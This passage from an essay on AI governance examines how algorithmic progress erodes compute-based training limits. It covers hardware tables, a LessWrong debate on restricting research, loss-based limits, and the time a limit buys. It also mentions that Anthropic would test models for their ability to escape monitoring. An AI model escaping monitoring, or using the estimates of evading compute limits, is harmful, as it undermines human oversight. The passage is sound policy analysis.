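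The table shows the same calculation at other rates. Today the job would take 3,200 of the gaming-class machines in the earlier example. The slowest rate is the one Rahman assumed for a world in which an agreement had slowed AI research.

| Yearly factor | Source | FLOP needed after three years | Machines needed for 90 days | Years until the run needs no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rahman | 3.0 × 10²³ | 950 | 11 |
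| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.7 × 10²² | 120 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 15 | 2.6 |
| 20 | Scher | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 | 1.5 |

Except in the top row, these figures assume that research continues at its recent pace. Scher was forecasting only one year ahead, and the bottom row extends that estimate much further.

The table also assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones, which is doubtful. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says that many improvements help little or not at all in small runs and become more valuable as runs grow. In Davidson's invented example, a new design saves about a tenth of the computation at 10²⁰ FLOP but three-quarters at 10²⁵. An evader with 15 gaming computers would therefore probably gain less than the table suggests.

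Even so, the trend is worrying for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that soon after leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, the novices could have enough computing power to train such models themselves, depending on how fast progress really is.

### Ten years or a hundred

The LessWrong discussion that produced the $1,000 rule for signed code was largely about how long a hardware limit could last. The contributor who proposed the rule thought it would be more than a hundred years before governments needed drastic controls on home computers. Another commenter replied that this estimate was far too long, because algorithms were improving as well as chips. The commenter thought that within 10 to 15 years, people could train models better than today's on equipment 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as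 a laptop, which would barely count as a data centre.

The contributor accepted that current rates of progress would lead there in 10 to 15 years, but argued that governments could stop the progress. The contributor also argued that governments would not need a surveillance state to keep people from acquiring more than $1 million of advanced hardware. So the two mainly disagreed about whether a government could slow the research.

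One of the gaming-class machines in the table can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is more than 300,000 times too large for it. That gap would close in about 7 years if algorithms became six times as efficient each year, in between 11 and 12 years if they became three times as efficient, and in 31 years at Rahman's rate. It would last a century only if progress slowed to less than 14 per cent a year. This rough calculation ignores the machine's limited memory, and nobody knows how far algorithms can improve.

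Limits on clusters would be enough to slow research if progress requires large experiments. The commenter thought small experiments would often be enough, and that governments would therefore also have to suppress research or its publication. The contributor was less sure that lessons from small experiments carry over to large models, and was about 85 per cent confident that ending industrial-scale investment would be enough. Nick Tarleton thought someone might discover a much more efficient approach through theory alone.

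Davidson's point about scale gives the contributor some support, because researchers limited to small experiments may wrongly discard ideas that work in large ones. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a limit on experiments doesn't affect methods researchers have already published, and it can't rule out the kind of theoretical discovery Tarleton had in mind.

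### Lowering the thresholds

Governments could lower their limits on a fixed schedule. To cancel out sixfold annual progress, they would have to divide every threshold by six each year. MIRI's registration threshold would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year and to less than half of one after two. After three years it would be about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is below the speed of a good gaming card. By then the limit on training would be about half the computation used for the five Romanian language models.

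A published schedule would at least give owners time to prepare, but the rules would reach home computers in about three years. The schedule is much more practical if research slows down. At Rahman's rate, the registration threshold would still be nearly five H100s after three years.

An alternative is to limit what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Better algorithms reduce the loss, so algorithmic progress does not make such a limit easier to evade.

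The loss does not measure what models learn later, however. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic would instead test finished models for their ability to escape monitoring and measure how much of the work of developing new AI they do. These tests would need the developer's cooperation, so they would not help against a secret project.

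### Restricting research and slowing chips

The contributor who wanted signed code would also restrict research on more efficient training, and compared this to the way governments discourage research on cheaper nuclear weapons. Another participant objected that physicists may freely publish research on lasers that could one day make it easier to enrich uranium, and that the authorities become interested only when someone starts to build an enrichment system. The first contributor accepted a similar line for AI, under which officials would leave related computer science alone but intervene if someone tried to publish a method that made training twice as efficient.

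A ban would probably discourage large companies from investing in more efficient training methods, but it would have considerable drawbacks. Officials would have to censor scientific papers, and the same methods that help an evader also make harmless models cheaper to train. Tarleton expected that many more people would want to do independent AI research than nuclear weapons research, so enforcement would restrict more speech. The contributor thought social stigma would help enforce a ban, as it does with nuclear weapons, but was less certain about how a ban would work across borders.

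AI systems could also do the research themselves. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. A government that restricted human researchers would then also have to restrict what people ask finished models to do.

Another option is to slow the improvement of chips, which the contributor was willing to halt if necessary, but this would achieve less than it once might have. Hernandez and Brown compared their 44-fold gain from algorithms with the 11-fold gain, or about 1.4-fold a year, that Moore's law, the traditional rule for improvement in chips, would give over the same seven years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips 1.4-fold, an evader with a fixed budget gets 100 times further in about 2.2 years. If chips stopped improving, it would take 2.6 years. The freeze would gain about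 five months, and everyone who uses a computer would have to go without faster chips, although it might gain more time if it also slowed research.

### Using the limit to gain time

Governments could also accept that the limit will fail eventually and decide how to use the years before it does. The time available is:

years = log(margin) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The margin is the computation a dangerous model would need today divided by the amount an evader could perform unnoticed. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a limit with a margin of 100 lasts 2.6 years. Making the limit a hundred times stricter would extend that to 5.1 years, while keeping the same limit but slowing progress to Rahman's rate would extend it to 11. Slowing research would therefore help more than making the limit much stricter, provided governments can do it.

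The contributor would spend the time building computers that protect their owners' privacy but refuse to run dangerous code, while Plan A would use it to develop AI under inspection. One participant in backslashN's discussion concluded from Anthropic's figures that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had assumed, and that the pause could not last as long. AI companies might shorten the pause further. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies facing a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better training methods.
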